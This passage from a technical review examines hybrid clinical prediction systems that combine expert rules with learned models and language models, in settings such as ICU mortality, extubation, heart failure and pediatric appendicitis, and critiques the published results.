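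Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, give figures from which the score can be worked by hand. They predicted when a child in intensive care could do without a breathing tube, and ranked 46 rules from the lowest chance of successful removal (1) to the highest (46). One rule covered children who had needed fairly low ventilator pressure but had a very low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (unresponsive) to 15 (fully alert). In the records, this group ranked 30th. The clinicians ranked it 4th, probably because of the coma score, and their answers had a standard deviation of 0.69:

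|30 − 4| / 0.69 = 37.7

Dividing by the standard deviation gives clinicians a lot of influence when they agree with each other. For another rule, the ranks differed by only 9 places, but the standard deviation was 0.29, so the score was 31. A third rule had twice the difference, 18 places, but its standard deviation was 0.82, so it scored 22 and received a smaller penalty. This makes sense if consensus reflects knowledge, but the division also penalizes a rule most heavily when all the clinicians make the same mistake about it.

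Gennatas and colleagues describe a variant that limits this effect by adding four times the largest standard deviation to the denominator. If the largest standard deviation were 1.06, the highest among the most disputed extubation rules, the last two scores would become 2.0 and 3.6, and the larger difference in rank would again count for more.

In the basic version, the refitted model minimises

total loss = mismatch with the records + λ × sum of (disagreement × |weight|) over all rules

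If λ is zero, the clinicians' answers have no effect. If it is very large, only rules with identical ranks survive.

Ranks also have a drawback, because a rule's rank depends on the other rules in the questionnaire. The clinicians thought that one group of children had the same risk as the whole sample, but the rule for that group ranked 32nd out of 46 because they had rated most of the other groups lower. It ranked 17th in the records and had the third-largest disagreement score. Comparing each group's estimated risk with its actual risk would avoid this problem, but clinicians would have to give percentages, which takes longer than choosing one of five answers.

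### Deaths in a Boston hospital

Gennatas and colleagues used 24,508 cases from 2001 to 2008 in MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Each case had 17 inputs, such as age, heart rate and coma score. Fifteen clinicians rated the 126 rules in 41 minutes on average. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by the clinicians' ranking, the death rate rose from each group to the next, so the ratings contained real knowledge.

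On the 30% of cases held back for testing, the rule model had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest. This result reflects only RuleFit's performance, because the clinicians gave their answers later. Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off, so the gap may partly reflect a poor cut-off for the forest.

To test the clinicians' contribution, the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by the difference in rank and removed the groups one at a time, starting with the largest disagreement. They tested the resulting models on three sets of records:

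- On held-back cases from MIMIC-II, removing rules made the predictions worse.
- On the same patients in MIMIC-III, a later release for which the database's keepers had derived many values afresh, removing the most disputed rules made them better.
- On new patients treated from 2008 to 2012, it also made them better.

Removing all but the 53 least disputed rules lowered performance even on the newer records, presumably because the model had become too simple.

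These results create a practical problem because developers usually choose a setting such as λ by testing on held-back cases from the same records. Those cases contain the same false patterns as the training data, so with enough of them, a λ of zero will score best. A developer would conclude that the clinicians had nothing to add, and would discover the mistake only after the hospital changed its software or treatments. Gennatas and colleagues therefore call for a separate validation set, ideally from another institution.

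Using the clinicians' answers also seemed to reduce the amount of training data needed. Models restricted to the less disputed rules reached their best performance on the newer records with about 400 training patients, while models with all the rules needed about 800. But the researchers used these patients only to set the weights. The rules, and the death rates that showed which rules were in dispute, came from the full training set of some 17,000 cases. A hospital with only 400 patients could not have repeated the procedure, although it could borrow the finished list of rules from a larger hospital. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested the models on MIMIC-III.

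### A miscoded score and a missing variable

The researchers examined the twelve most disputed rules, six in each direction, and found two faults in a database that thousands of papers had cited.

Staff could not assess the responsiveness of patients with a breathing tube, and the database gave these patients the lowest possible coma score. Clinicians who saw a group with very low scores expected many deaths. The later release allowed the researchers to identify the patients with tubes. Among low-scoring patients, 28% of the 1,236 without a tube died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 with one. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart would estimate a risk of about 20% for both, which underestimates the danger for patients who are truly unresponsive.

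The other fault concerned the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a good sign, yet in the records some groups with high ratios had more deaths than the clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. One disputed rule applied above 336.67, just over that average, so it left out everyone whose ratio nobody had measured. Nearly all of those patients were breathing without a tube, while about 60% of the patients with a measured ratio had one. Among patients above the limit, 4.6% of those without a tube died and 13% of those with one:

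0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 4.6% ≈ 10%

The rule had mostly picked out patients with breathing tubes, but the data did not record who had one. The clinicians had judged the oxygen ratio by its medical meaning, and they were right about patients without a tube. The ratio was the most important input in a random forest that predicted death, and it also influenced the clinicians' answers the most. A list of important variables would therefore have suggested that the model and the clinicians agreed.

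In six of the twelve rules, however, the clinicians seem to have been mistaken. They overestimated the risk of patients over about 75 whose other measurements were fairly good, and underestimated the effect of high urea and bilirubin, waste products that build up when the kidneys or liver fail. Earlier research had linked high levels of both to death. The method penalises these six sound rules in the same way as the three that the data faults explain. The remaining three rules involve low coma scores, so the same miscoding may explain them too.

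### Results in other patients

Researchers have since applied all or part of the method to other problems. The table compares models before and after expert input. All figures are AUROCs except those for sudden instability, which are F1 scores.

| Prediction | Tested on the same source | Tested on another source |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a child's breathing tube | 0.817 → 0.814 | 0.791 → 0.799 |
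| Sudden instability in intensive care | 0.52 → 0.56 | 0.46–0.48 → 0.53 (includes other changes) |
| Death within a year of a liver transplant | 0.719 → 0.707 | Not tested |

Digitale and colleagues trained their model at one children's hospital and tested it at another in the same health system. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists took a median of 20 minutes to rate the 46 rules. Expert input made no statistically significant difference at the first hospital. It brought a small but significant gain at the second, though the researchers doubt that this gain matters clinically.

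Most of the gain may come from removing a single rule. With only the most disputed rule removed, the AUROC at the second hospital was 0.797, and removing two more rules added less than 0.002. The most disputed rule covered children 12 hours after intubation. None of these children had the breathing tube removed successfully in the training data, but the share who did was 0.2 in the held-back cases and 0.4 at the second hospital. A simple check for rules based on a rate of exactly zero might have found this rule without a survey.

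The gain is hard to interpret for two more reasons. The researchers refitted the rules with a different kind of regression but report no model that used it on all 46 rules without the clinicians' answers, so some of the improvement could come from the new regression. They also had no third hospital to use for deciding how many rules to drop, so 0.799 is the best score of seven versions evaluated on the test patients.

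In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians a much larger role. Their system uses second-by-second readings of pulse, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen to warn of a dangerous fall in blood pressure or oxygen within three hours. A random forest trained on patients in Guangzhou produced 3,198 rules, and a sparse regression reduced them to 389. Three clinicians scored each rule for plausibility. The researchers say they dropped rules that both had the lowest plausibility score and ranked in the least accurate third. This criterion could account for at most 130 rules, but 209 were removed. The researchers also excluded rules in which the same vital sign both rose and fell, which may explain some of the others.

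Fifteen clinicians then reviewed the remaining 180 rules against the cases that had triggered them, and could change a rule's conditions or add new ones by majority vote. Afterwards a program searched for the best thresholds for the edited rules. The F1 score on Guangzhou patients rose from 0.48 to 0.52 after the sparse regression, and to 0.56 after the clinicians' edits and the threshold search. The researchers did not test new thresholds alone, so it is unclear how much of the second increase came from the edits. The table's figures for the Boston records compare the finished system with the original forest, so they also include the effect of the sparse regression.

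On the Boston records, the finished system gave about one alert per patient every 20 hours, and more than 70% of its alerts were correct. But it caught only 1,045 of 2,529 events, with a median warning of 20 minutes. The forest, with its cut-off set for the best F1 score, caught 1,109 events with a median warning of 40 minutes, but gave more false alarms. Wang and colleagues suggest that expert-derived rules tend to be conservative. If so, clinicians may have preferred rules that describe a patient who is already visibly declining, because those are easiest to recognise as plausible.

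In the liver transplant work, expert input seems to have made predictions slightly worse. The model used records of 1,384 patients at University of California hospitals, and 15 liver specialists rated its rules. Dropping the most disputed quarter of the rules lowered the AUROC for death within one year and within 90 days (the latter from 0.707 to 0.678). Neither fall was significant, but only about 30 of the test patients died within a year, so a real effect could easily go undetected. The specialists ranked a high score on MELD-Na, a standard measure of liver failure, as the most important sign of danger, but it ranked tenth in the model. They may have relied too much on a familiar score. But the score may simply have distinguished less well among these patients than among liver patients in general, because nearly all of them were severely ill, with a median score of 34 on admission.

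Expert input helped most clearly when the new records differed from the training data, as one would expect if clinicians mainly remove patterns peculiar to one database. The Guangzhou system is the exception, perhaps because its clinicians rewrote rules as well as removing them.

### A hundred rules or ten thousand

Ng draws on five systems to recommend steering the training for high-dimensional data. None of the studies above tests this properly, because they all had more patients than variables. The extubation model came closest, with 329 variables for 682 children in the training set. But sparse regression reduced those variables, and the clinicians saw only what was left. If it had kept a misleading rule and dropped a sound one that covered much the same patients, the clinicians could not have restored the sound one.

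Asking clinicians about more rules soon becomes impractical. At the Boston survey's pace of about 20 seconds per rule, each clinician would need 11 hours for all 2,000 original rules and 54 hours for 10,000. Their answers would probably get worse well before the end.

A *monotonic constraint* requires only one judgement per variable from the developer, for example that the estimated risk must never fall as creatinine rises. The program enforces this throughout training. In a boosted tree, it rejects any split that would give patients with higher creatinine a lower risk, and it limits later splits so that they cannot undo this order. The constraint rules out violations for every patient, whereas the troponin penalty described at the start only discouraged them.

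*Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* (Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues, 2026) used these constraints to update SOFA, a points score for organ failure whose thresholds experts set in 1996. Its program divides each measurement into bands and learns the increase in points from one band to the next, which cannot be negative. If the increases between four creatinine bands were 3, 0 and 4, for example, the bands would score 0, 3, 3 and 7 points. On patients from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the new score had an AUROC of 0.811 for death in intensive care, compared with 0.751 for a version of the old score and 0.818 for boosted trees without constraints. A score that doctors can add up by hand was therefore almost as accurate as the boosted trees, at least among the 10% of patients whose records were complete enough to include.

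The researchers left one variable, blood pressure, unconstrained. The database stored each patient's most abnormal reading in either direction, so both very low and very high values were signs of danger. A one-way constraint would have been wrong, even though a doctor might well say that lower pressure means higher risk. Choosing a constraint requires someone who knows how the hospital recorded the variable as well as what it means.

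*Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko, 2026) applied constraints to a larger model with 61 inputs. For example, the constraints prevented higher creatinine from lowering the estimated risk of kidney injury and higher urine output from raising it. The AUROC was 0.88 in cross-validation, 0.84 on patients from later years and 0.82 at seven hospitals in another region. All three figures are for the constrained model, so they show that a constrained model can perform well on new patients, but not that the constraints improve performance.

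A language model can also supply the expected direction of each effect. In *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a risk score for brain injury in children from five yes-or-no questions about the clinical notes. In one version, a normal coma score raised the estimated risk. The researchers then accepted a question only if its effect matched the direction supplied by a language model. This constraint removed an effect that no doctor would have accepted, and the AUROC stayed at 0.90.

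This approach could in principle provide directions for thousands of variables, but most genes have no established direction. The pathway catalogues behind P-NET had the same gap. Constraints on combinations of variables are even harder to specify. *Prediction of Blood Transfusion Need and Dose*, a study of patients with bleeding in the upper gut, describes a boosted-tree framework that adds a list of which pairs of variables may interact. An expert could review the 190 pairs formed by twenty variables in an afternoon, but 10,000 variables form about 50 million pairs. Ng's recommendation is therefore plausible for a few hundred clinical measurements with known directions, but untested for genomic data.

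Constraints are also poor at revealing faults. A constraint on the oxygen ratio would have stopped the Boston model from treating a high ratio as dangerous, but nobody would have discovered the missing variable behind the pattern. A constraint on the coma score would still have left truly unresponsive patients in the same group as patients with tubes. In Feng and colleagues' first model, a brain bleed raised a child's predicted risk, as any doctor would expect. The clinical team objected because doctors usually learn of a bleed only from the scan that the score was supposed to help them decide on. Many of the children turned out to have arrived with a diagnosis or scan results from another hospital. Without such cases, the model's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. No monotonic constraint could have caught this error, because the direction of the effect was right. The team spent one to two hours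 on each of four rounds of review.

### Data fault or mistaken expert

A large disagreement score shows only that someone should investigate. The Boston and extubation studies suggest some ways to find the cause.

One way to check whether the data or the clinicians are wrong is to split the disputed group by how the data were produced, for instance into patients with measured and filled-in values, or treated and untreated patients. The dispute over the oxygen ratio disappeared once the researchers separated patients with and without a breathing tube, which suggested that the problem was in the data. If the clinicians' estimate still disagrees with the data in every subgroup, the clinicians are more likely to be mistaken. When the relevant variable is missing from the records, clinicians may be able to name it. A researcher can show them two patients who look alike in the records but received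 different treatment, and ask what could explain the difference.

It also helps to check a pattern against earlier research or data from other hospitals. Earlier research supported the effects of urea and bilirubin, so the clinicians were probably wrong about them. The rate of zero in the extubation data did not recur at the second hospital, so there was reason to doubt that rule. Some patterns are real at one hospital but weak at another. In Feng and colleagues' data, loss of consciousness was a strong sign of brain injury at a trauma centre but much less useful at another hospital with a broader mix of patients. The model's AUROC was 0.93 at the trauma centre and 0.71 at the other hospital. After the researchers gave the two hospitals equal weight in training, the lower figure rose to 0.86.

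Digitale and colleagues suspect that clinicians misunderstood the phrase "12 hours intubated" in the most disputed rule. It meant that the child still had a breathing tube at 12 hours, but clinicians may have pictured a child whom doctors already considered ready to breathe without one. Asking a few of the clinicians to explain their answers would quickly show whether they misread the phrase.

The remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement. If a variable was miscoded, the developer should correct it, retrain the model and survey the clinicians again. If the rule is sound and the clinicians misjudged it, it should stay in the model without a penalty, and may be worth teaching to them. The disagreement penalty is best kept for disagreements that nobody can explain.

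Sometimes the records and the clinicians are both right, as in the troponin example at the start, where prompt treatment made the sickest patients look safe. Gennatas and colleagues cite a real model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma because doctors had treated them faster and more aggressively. Clinicians who call asthma dangerous mean the risk without that treatment, which cannot be estimated from records of patients who all received it.

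## Heart failure: a rule engine supplied by learned models

*Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of heart failure* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2020) used a learned decision tree to find gaps in rules that doctors had written. This reversed the approach of the intensive care studies, in which clinicians corrected rules that a program had learned from records.

In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood to meet the body's needs. Doctors divide the condition into types by the ejection fraction, the share of the left ventricle's blood that it pumps out with each beat. The fraction is below 40% in the reduced type, from 40% to just under 50% in the mid-range type, and at least 50% in the preserved type. Doctors often miss the preserved type because the heart's pumping looks normal.

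### Filling the gaps in the doctors' tree

Doctors at a Korean hospital turned guidelines and their own experience into a decision tree with 14 factors and four possible answers (one of the three types of heart failure, or no heart failure). The researchers then used five algorithms to fit trees to the records of 600 patients, and kept the tree they ranked highest. That tree relied mainly on three ultrasound measurements: the ejection fraction, the volume of the left atrium, and the speed of blood leaking back through a heart valve.

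To merge the two trees, the researchers looked for paths that the learned tree had and the doctors' tree lacked. The learned tree began with the ejection fraction, while the doctors' tree began with signs and symptoms and had no path for patients whose symptoms were missing from the record. The merged tree adds a path for these patients, labelled "not available", which leads to the ejection fraction.

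According to Choi and colleagues, the number of rules then "increased drastically". Each path from the top of a tree to an answer is one rule, and a new branch needs its own copy of everything below it. If 40 paths led from the ejection fraction to an answer, one new branch above it would add 40 rules. In an extreme case, where a tree checks 14 yes-or-no factors in every patient, adding "not available" as a third answer to each would raise the number of paths from 2¹⁴ = 16,384 to 3¹⁴, or almost 4.8 million. Doctors can still read the path for one patient, but they can hardly review such a tree in full, and anyone who changes a cut-off has to change it in every copy.

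The researchers tested the trees on 598 other patients, 490 of whom had heart failure. The table shows the share each tree classified correctly. The last figure for the doctors' tree is derived from its other results.

| Tree | All 598 patients | Ejection fraction below 50% (262) | Preserved type (228) | No heart failure (108) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' | 90% | 100% | 82% | about 82% |
| Learned | 88.5% | 100% | 79% | 80.5% |
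| Merged | 98.3% | 100% | 99.6% | 91.7% |

Overall accuracy makes all three trees look better than they are, because a program that diagnosed heart failure in everyone would be right for 82% of these patients. The 262 patients with a low ejection fraction were easy to classify, because the trees receive that measurement and nearly everyone without heart failure had a normal one. It was harder to distinguish heart failure with preserved ejection fraction from no heart failure. Of the 336 patients in these two groups, the doctors' tree classified about 276 correctly, the learned tree 267 and the merged tree 326.

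This is a large gain, but the new path may not explain all of it. Missing symptoms should also have caused the doctors' tree to misdiagnose some of the 262 patients with a low ejection fraction, yet it diagnosed all of them correctly. Choi and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.99 for the merged tree. These figures do not fit their other results, because one missed patient among 490 and nine false diagnoses among 108 would give 0.998 and 0.92.

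The test patients were probably easier to tell apart than patients in a clinic, because the researchers drew those without heart failure at random from the hospital's records. NT-proBNP, a blood marker that rises in heart failure, averaged 82 in the patients without the condition and 10,075 in those with it.

A second, more realistic test included 97 patients who came to the outpatient clinic with breathlessness, 43 of whom had heart failure. The merged tree agreed with heart failure specialists on 98% of the patients, while doctors from other specialties agreed with them on 76%. These doctors misdiagnosed almost half of the patients with the preserved type. The system could therefore help where no heart failure specialist is available. But the specialists used a written definition much like the guidelines behind the doctors' tree, so some of the agreement comes from similar criteria. All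 the patients also came from one hospital.

The system is a borderline case of the model-before-rules form (MLRB), because machine learning supplied some of its rules rather than facts about each patient. Only the rule engine runs when a patient arrives, so an error from the learning stage stays in the rule base, where a reviewer can find it. A model that prepares facts can make a new error with every patient.

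Developers now use language models to write such rules. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model medical knowledge about the variables and a statistical summary of the training data. The model drafted rules as program code, then revised them in small edits guided by its errors. Xu and colleagues report that the rules predicted about as well as leading learned models, with the clearest advantage on small datasets and those with few ill patients.

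### A language model as the reader

In the Korean clinic, a person had to enter each patient's data into a research form because security rules prevented extracting it directly from the hospital's records. In the version of this architecture common in 2026, a language model reads the notes and fills in the form, and a fixed step then produces the conclusion.

In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, Bateni and Abdolali (2026) built such a system, ClaMPAPP, for children with suspected appendicitis. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, extracts 36 variables from a note, such as nausea, the white blood cell count and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound. A validator marks values as missing if they fall outside plausible ranges, such as 35 to 42 °C for body temperature. XGBoost, a boosted-tree model that accepts missing values, then estimates the risk of appendicitis. The conclusion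 comes from this second learned model, and the only expert rules are the range checks and the formulas for two appendicitis scores.

Bateni and Abdolali trained XGBoost on 580 children from a hospital in Regensburg. They tested the system on 202 others from Regensburg and 301 from Düsseldorf. They also had several language models diagnose the children directly from the notes.

| System | Regensburg: missed (of 86) | Regensburg: false alarms (of 116) | Düsseldorf: missed (of 230) | Düsseldorf: false alarms (of 71) |
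|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| o3-pro alone | 7 | 43 | 67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |

ClaMPAPP was clearly the best in Regensburg. In Düsseldorf it missed far fewer children with appendicitis than the language models in the table, but it wrongly flagged 43 of the 71 children who did not have it. The average of its sensitivity and specificity there was 66%, compared with 76% for GPT-5.5. It therefore missed fewer cases because it flagged children more readily, not because it was better at distinguishing those with appendicitis from those without.

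ClaMPAPP also had an advantage in the comparison because its XGBoost model was trained on data from 580 local children, and the language models were not. One of ClaMPAPP's inputs was the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives.

The order of information in the notes affected both systems' accuracy. When Bateni and Abdolali swapped the two halves of each Regensburg note, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, while ClaMPAPP's fell only from 85% to 81%. But in Düsseldorf, the same swap raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 71% to 80% and lowered ClaMPAPP's from 81% to 76%, the same accuracy as flagging every child. Such swings are a good reason not to rely on a language model's diagnosis alone, but these results do not show that a fixed later step is always steadier.

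One row of the results may contain a copying mistake. ClaMPAPP's four counts for Düsseldorf are identical to those of LightGBM, a different model, applied to the original table of patient data. XGBoost, which ClaMPAPP uses, missed 19 children and falsely flagged 38 when applied to that table. Correcting the row would change the comparison with the language models little, but the loss of accuracy from using notes instead of the table in Düsseldorf is unknown. In Regensburg, XGBoost missed 1 child and raised 20 false alarms among 200 when it used the table, and missed 2 and raised 28 among 202 when it used the notes.

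Real notes would probably lead to more errors. Bateni and Abdolali had no original notes, so they used a template to turn the table into text, then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite it. The same model later read the text. The results recite laboratory values in simple language, without the abbreviations, typing errors and copied passages found in notes from a busy emergency department. According to *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, very few studies have tested extraction directly on emergency department reports, and researchers have rarely measured how extraction errors affect the resulting predictions.

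Furlan (2026) describes a system for syncope (fainting) in which decision trees give the final answer. The trees separate faints with a cardiovascular cause from others and predict adverse events within 30 days. The researchers enrolled 266 patients at three hospitals and trained the trees on a dataset that language models had augmented. Doctors can follow each prediction through the tree and read its automatically generated report.

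The scores were modest, with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.57 for the cause and 0.43 for adverse events. If 60 of the 266 patients had a cardiovascular cause, for example, a tree that found 42 of them and wrongly flagged 23 others would score about 0.57. That tree would miss 18 potentially dangerous faints, which is too many for a system that decides whom to send home.

The same research group had already built a hybrid without language models. Dipaola, Gatti and colleagues (2023), in *A Hybrid Model for 30-Day Syncope Prognosis Prediction in the Emergency Department*, combined XGBoost with knowledge-based rules and raised the AUROC for adverse events from 0.73 to 0.81. An AUROC cannot be compared with a Matthews coefficient, so these figures do not show which of the two systems predicts better.

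### How reading errors add up

Suppose a rule needs eight facts from a note, and a language model extracts each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all eight are right in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of patients. To get all eight right in 95% of patients, the model would have to extract each fact correctly about 99.4% of the time.

Errors may not be independent. The share of patients with all eight facts correct would be 95% if the errors all fell in the same confusing notes, and 60% if no patient had more than one error. Bateni and Abdolali's check of their artificial notes suggests that independence is a fair approximation. They compared about 20 facts in each of 31 notes with the original table and found errors in 3.4% of the facts. If those errors were independent, half of the notes would have no errors, and 14 of the 31 (45%) had none. These errors were made in writing the notes,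 but the same calculation applies to errors made in reading them.

The effect of a misread fact depends on the rule. With the same 95% accuracy, a rule that requires all eight signs would miss 34% of the patients who have them all, and a rule that requires any one of the eight would flag 34% of the patients who have none. Misread facts affect a points score less, because one wrong point matters only if it moves the patient into another risk group.

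Measured accuracy on real notes can be well below 95%. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a radiation oncology study, a language model's values matched the hospital's routine data 84% of the time. A manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine values were themselves wrong, so not every mismatch was a model error. Older models also made errors when summarising notes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports invented information in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and clinically relevant omissions in 47%.

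The rule engine can make such errors harder to notice. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid derivation from a misread fact yields a wrong answer that is just as convincing as a language model's faulty reasoning. A clinician who checks every step of the derivation will find no mistake, because the error is in the fact it started from.

### Quotes, unknowns and withheld answers

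One remedy is to make the model quote its source for each fact. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a design called Model as Sensor, in which the language model returns each value with a word-for-word quote and a separate program checks that the quote occurs in the document. A rule then accepts the value only if the program found the quote and that kind of document can establish that kind of fact. The system keeps rejected values on file with the reason for rejection.

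The check catches invented facts but not misunderstood ones. For example, "Heart attack at 50" may be a real quote about the patient's father. A clinician who sees the quote in context can spot this in seconds, which is a good reason to display it. ClaMPAPP's range check has a similar limit, because it would accept a white cell count of 7 where the note gives 17. It also treats any count below 3 as missing, even in a child whose count really is that low.

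Facts missing from a note are a separate problem. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) deals with language models that extract facts for published scores such as HEART, which estimates risk in patients with chest pain. The standard benchmark for this task, MedCalc-Bench, treats anything the note leaves out as absent or normal.

HEART gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate risk and 7 or more high risk. Suppose the note on the 61-year-old woman with chest pain gives her one point each for history, age and troponin but does not mention her ECG or risk factors. If the program treats both as normal, it gives her a score of 3 and classifies her as low risk. Her true score could be anything from 3 to 7, so she could belong to any of the three groups.

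The program should therefore mark both items as unknown and request them. It can do without a missing item if the lowest and highest possible totals fall in the same risk group, which is simple to calculate. For example, if another patient has 4 points from four items and only the risk factors are missing, the total will be between 4 and 6, so the risk is moderate either way.

This is harder for language models. According to *Unknown is not normal*, they often assign a risk group without enough facts to determine it, and decline to answer when they do have enough. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests this ability by allowing "unable to determine" as an answer. Handschuh and colleagues add that a program should record a failed call to the model separately from an unknown fact, so that a technical fault is not mistaken for information missing from the note.

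A system can also withhold its answer when two readings of the same note disagree. Suppose there are eight yes-or-no facts, and two independent readings each have a 95% chance of getting any one fact right. The readings agree on all eight facts in only 45% of patients, but in 98% of those patients every fact is correct. The other 55% need a clinician. But if the model makes the same mistakes both times, the readings always agree, and a third of the patients have at least one wrong fact.

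On questions about legal contracts, Li and colleagues tested a further check in which a language model compares each fact used in the answer with the source again. With one model, DeepSeek, this removed a quarter of the wrong answers that remained after two readings were required to agree, but the system also answered fewer questions. The model that rechecks a fact may make the same mistake as the model that first read it.

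Li and colleagues also used a set of 1,100 medical calculations. When they gave the withheld cases to the same language model without the checks, accuracy over all cases rose by 4.9 percentage points for DeepSeek and 13.9 for another model, Seed. So the checks, like the diabetes filter, had held back many cases that the model could answer correctly.

### Whether a strong language model still needs rules

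The traditional argument for a rule engine is that a language model can have learned a rule and still apply it wrongly. *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* cites earlier work in which ChatGPT, without tools, gave wrong answers in about a third of medical calculation trials. On MedCalc-Bench, models misread the note, chose the wrong equation or made arithmetic mistakes. Program code avoids wrong equations and arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't prevent a model from misreading the note.

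Language models have improved much since those tests, and the catalogue by Handschuh and colleagues provides some of the best evidence on whether they still need rules. It describes thirteen ways to couple a language model with rules. In Model Proposes, Rules Dispose, for example, the model suggests an action and the rules allow or refuse it. In Fail-Safe Union, several sources judge a case and the system adopts the strictest verdict. The researchers fixed the designs and criteria of their main experiments in advance and report where the rules did not help.

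In the largest experiment, a model worked through invented intake protocols. It either applied the rules written in its instructions or answered questions while a rule engine applied the rules.

| Questions in the protocol | Model alone, correct runs | Model with rule engine, correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 48 | at least 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 64 | 39 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 96 | 31 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

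The hybrid decided all of its 770 runs correctly. The model alone was not measurably worse until the protocol reached 64 questions. Of the model's 50 errors in the two longest protocols, 45 were unsafe.

In three other situations, the language model alone did as well or better. It decided all 12 runs of a simple five-document review correctly, at less than half the hybrid's cost and in a third of the time. In long conversations, discounts on repeated input removed the hybrid's cost advantage. A small open model with 8 billion parameters extracted facts worse in the hybrid than alone (45% against 60%), because it often quoted inaccurately and the strict quote rule then rejected correct values. Developers who require quotes should first check how accurately their model can quote.

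HEART has five items, far below the 64 questions at which the model alone began to fail. For one short score, a strong model will probably apply the rule correctly nearly every time, and reading the facts more accurately will help more than adding a rule engine. With eight facts, raising the accuracy of reading each one from 95% to 99% increases the share of patients with no errors from 66% to 92%. If the model already applies the rule correctly in 99% of cases, a rule engine can correct only the remaining 1%.

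Still, "not measurably worse" is a weak assurance for a hospital. A true error rate of 10% could produce two errors in 60 runs, and a rate of several per cent could produce none. The larger total of 770 correct runs is more reassuring, but the protocols were synthetic, and most of the measurements used one family of models. The researchers also developed the rule engine used in the experiments.

Their tests also used the rules as the standard for a correct answer. Medical rules can be wrong, as the glucose limit in the diabetes rule probably was, and a rule engine would repeat the error for every patient. A strong language model might detect the error, but it might also depart from a sound rule without good reason.

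Handschuh and colleagues recommend a hybrid of rules and learned models if a decision needs an audit trail, if some actions must never happen, or if people need to test a change to the rules before it takes effect. Several of these conditions apply to emergency triage. Hospitals that keep patient records on their own computers have another reason to use a hybrid, because they may have to use smaller models. Among six local models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, one with 9 billion was good enough for single decisions in the hybrid, and none was good enough without the rules.

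### Large data and joined data

Ng recommends the model-before-rules form for large datasets and for data from many sources. Dataset size matters less now that language models can read notes without local training, and published scores such as HEART need no local data either. Choi and colleagues developed their system on data from only 600 patients, and Bateni and Abdolali used only 580, so a small hospital need not rule out this form.

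A rule engine supplied by a learned model does have an advantage when a question covers many documents. Handschuh and colleagues used 376 documents on 100 business agreements and requested complete lists, such as every agreement with a certain property. At a low reasoning setting, the language model alone produced no exact list in six attempts. When the model extracted facts and rules compiled the lists, all ten answers were correct. Extraction cost 43.6 cents once, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so by these figures extraction pays for itself after about 36 questions. A hospital also needs complete lists when it looks for every patient with an overdue test, and extracting facts from a patient's record once could likewise serve many scores and alerts.

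There is less evidence on joining different sources. A rule can use a fact from a note, a laboratory result and an ultrasound measurement together, as long as each has a clear meaning. But ClaMPAPP's notes all came from one table, so the test did not involve joining sources. Choi and colleagues found that the system agreed less with specialists when it received only three ultrasound measurements instead of the full set. This suggests that more information helps, but all the measurements came from the same examination.

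More sources also mean more facts that can be wrong. At 95% accuracy per fact, 20 facts are all correct in only 36% of patients. Combining sources reduces this problem only where they record the same fact. If a nurse's note records no fever but the thermometer reading is 38.6 °C, a rule can use the measurement or refer the conflict to a clinician. Many important facts, such as when the pain began, appear only in the note, so a misreading can't be checked against a second source.

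## Adult ADHD and acute abdominal pain: rules and a model side by side

In a parallel system (PERML), the rules do not get their facts from the learned model. If the rules and the model make different mistakes, comparing their answers exposes some of those mistakes. We can count how many using published results from a British system for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults.

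### Yes, no or a specialist

ADHD causes lasting inattention, hyperactivity or impulsiveness. Few British clinicians are trained to diagnose it in adults, and patients can wait up to three years. Tachmazidis, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A hybrid AI approach for supporting clinical diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity*, describe software that settles the clear-cut cases at an NHS clinic in Yorkshire and leaves the rest to senior specialists.

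The clinic's patients fill in questionnaires about depression, anxiety, drinking, drug use and other problems. A trained clinician also takes them through the Diagnostic Interview for ADHD in adults (DIVA), which scores inattention and hyperactivity from 0 to 9, once for childhood and once for adulthood. Over three interviews, the researchers turned the experience of one leading ADHD expert into rules. In outline, and in order of priority, the rules are:

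1. If the DIVA scores are below a threshold, the answer is "no".
2. If there are several signs of other problems, the answer is "expert".
3. If the DIVA scores are above the threshold, the answer is "yes".

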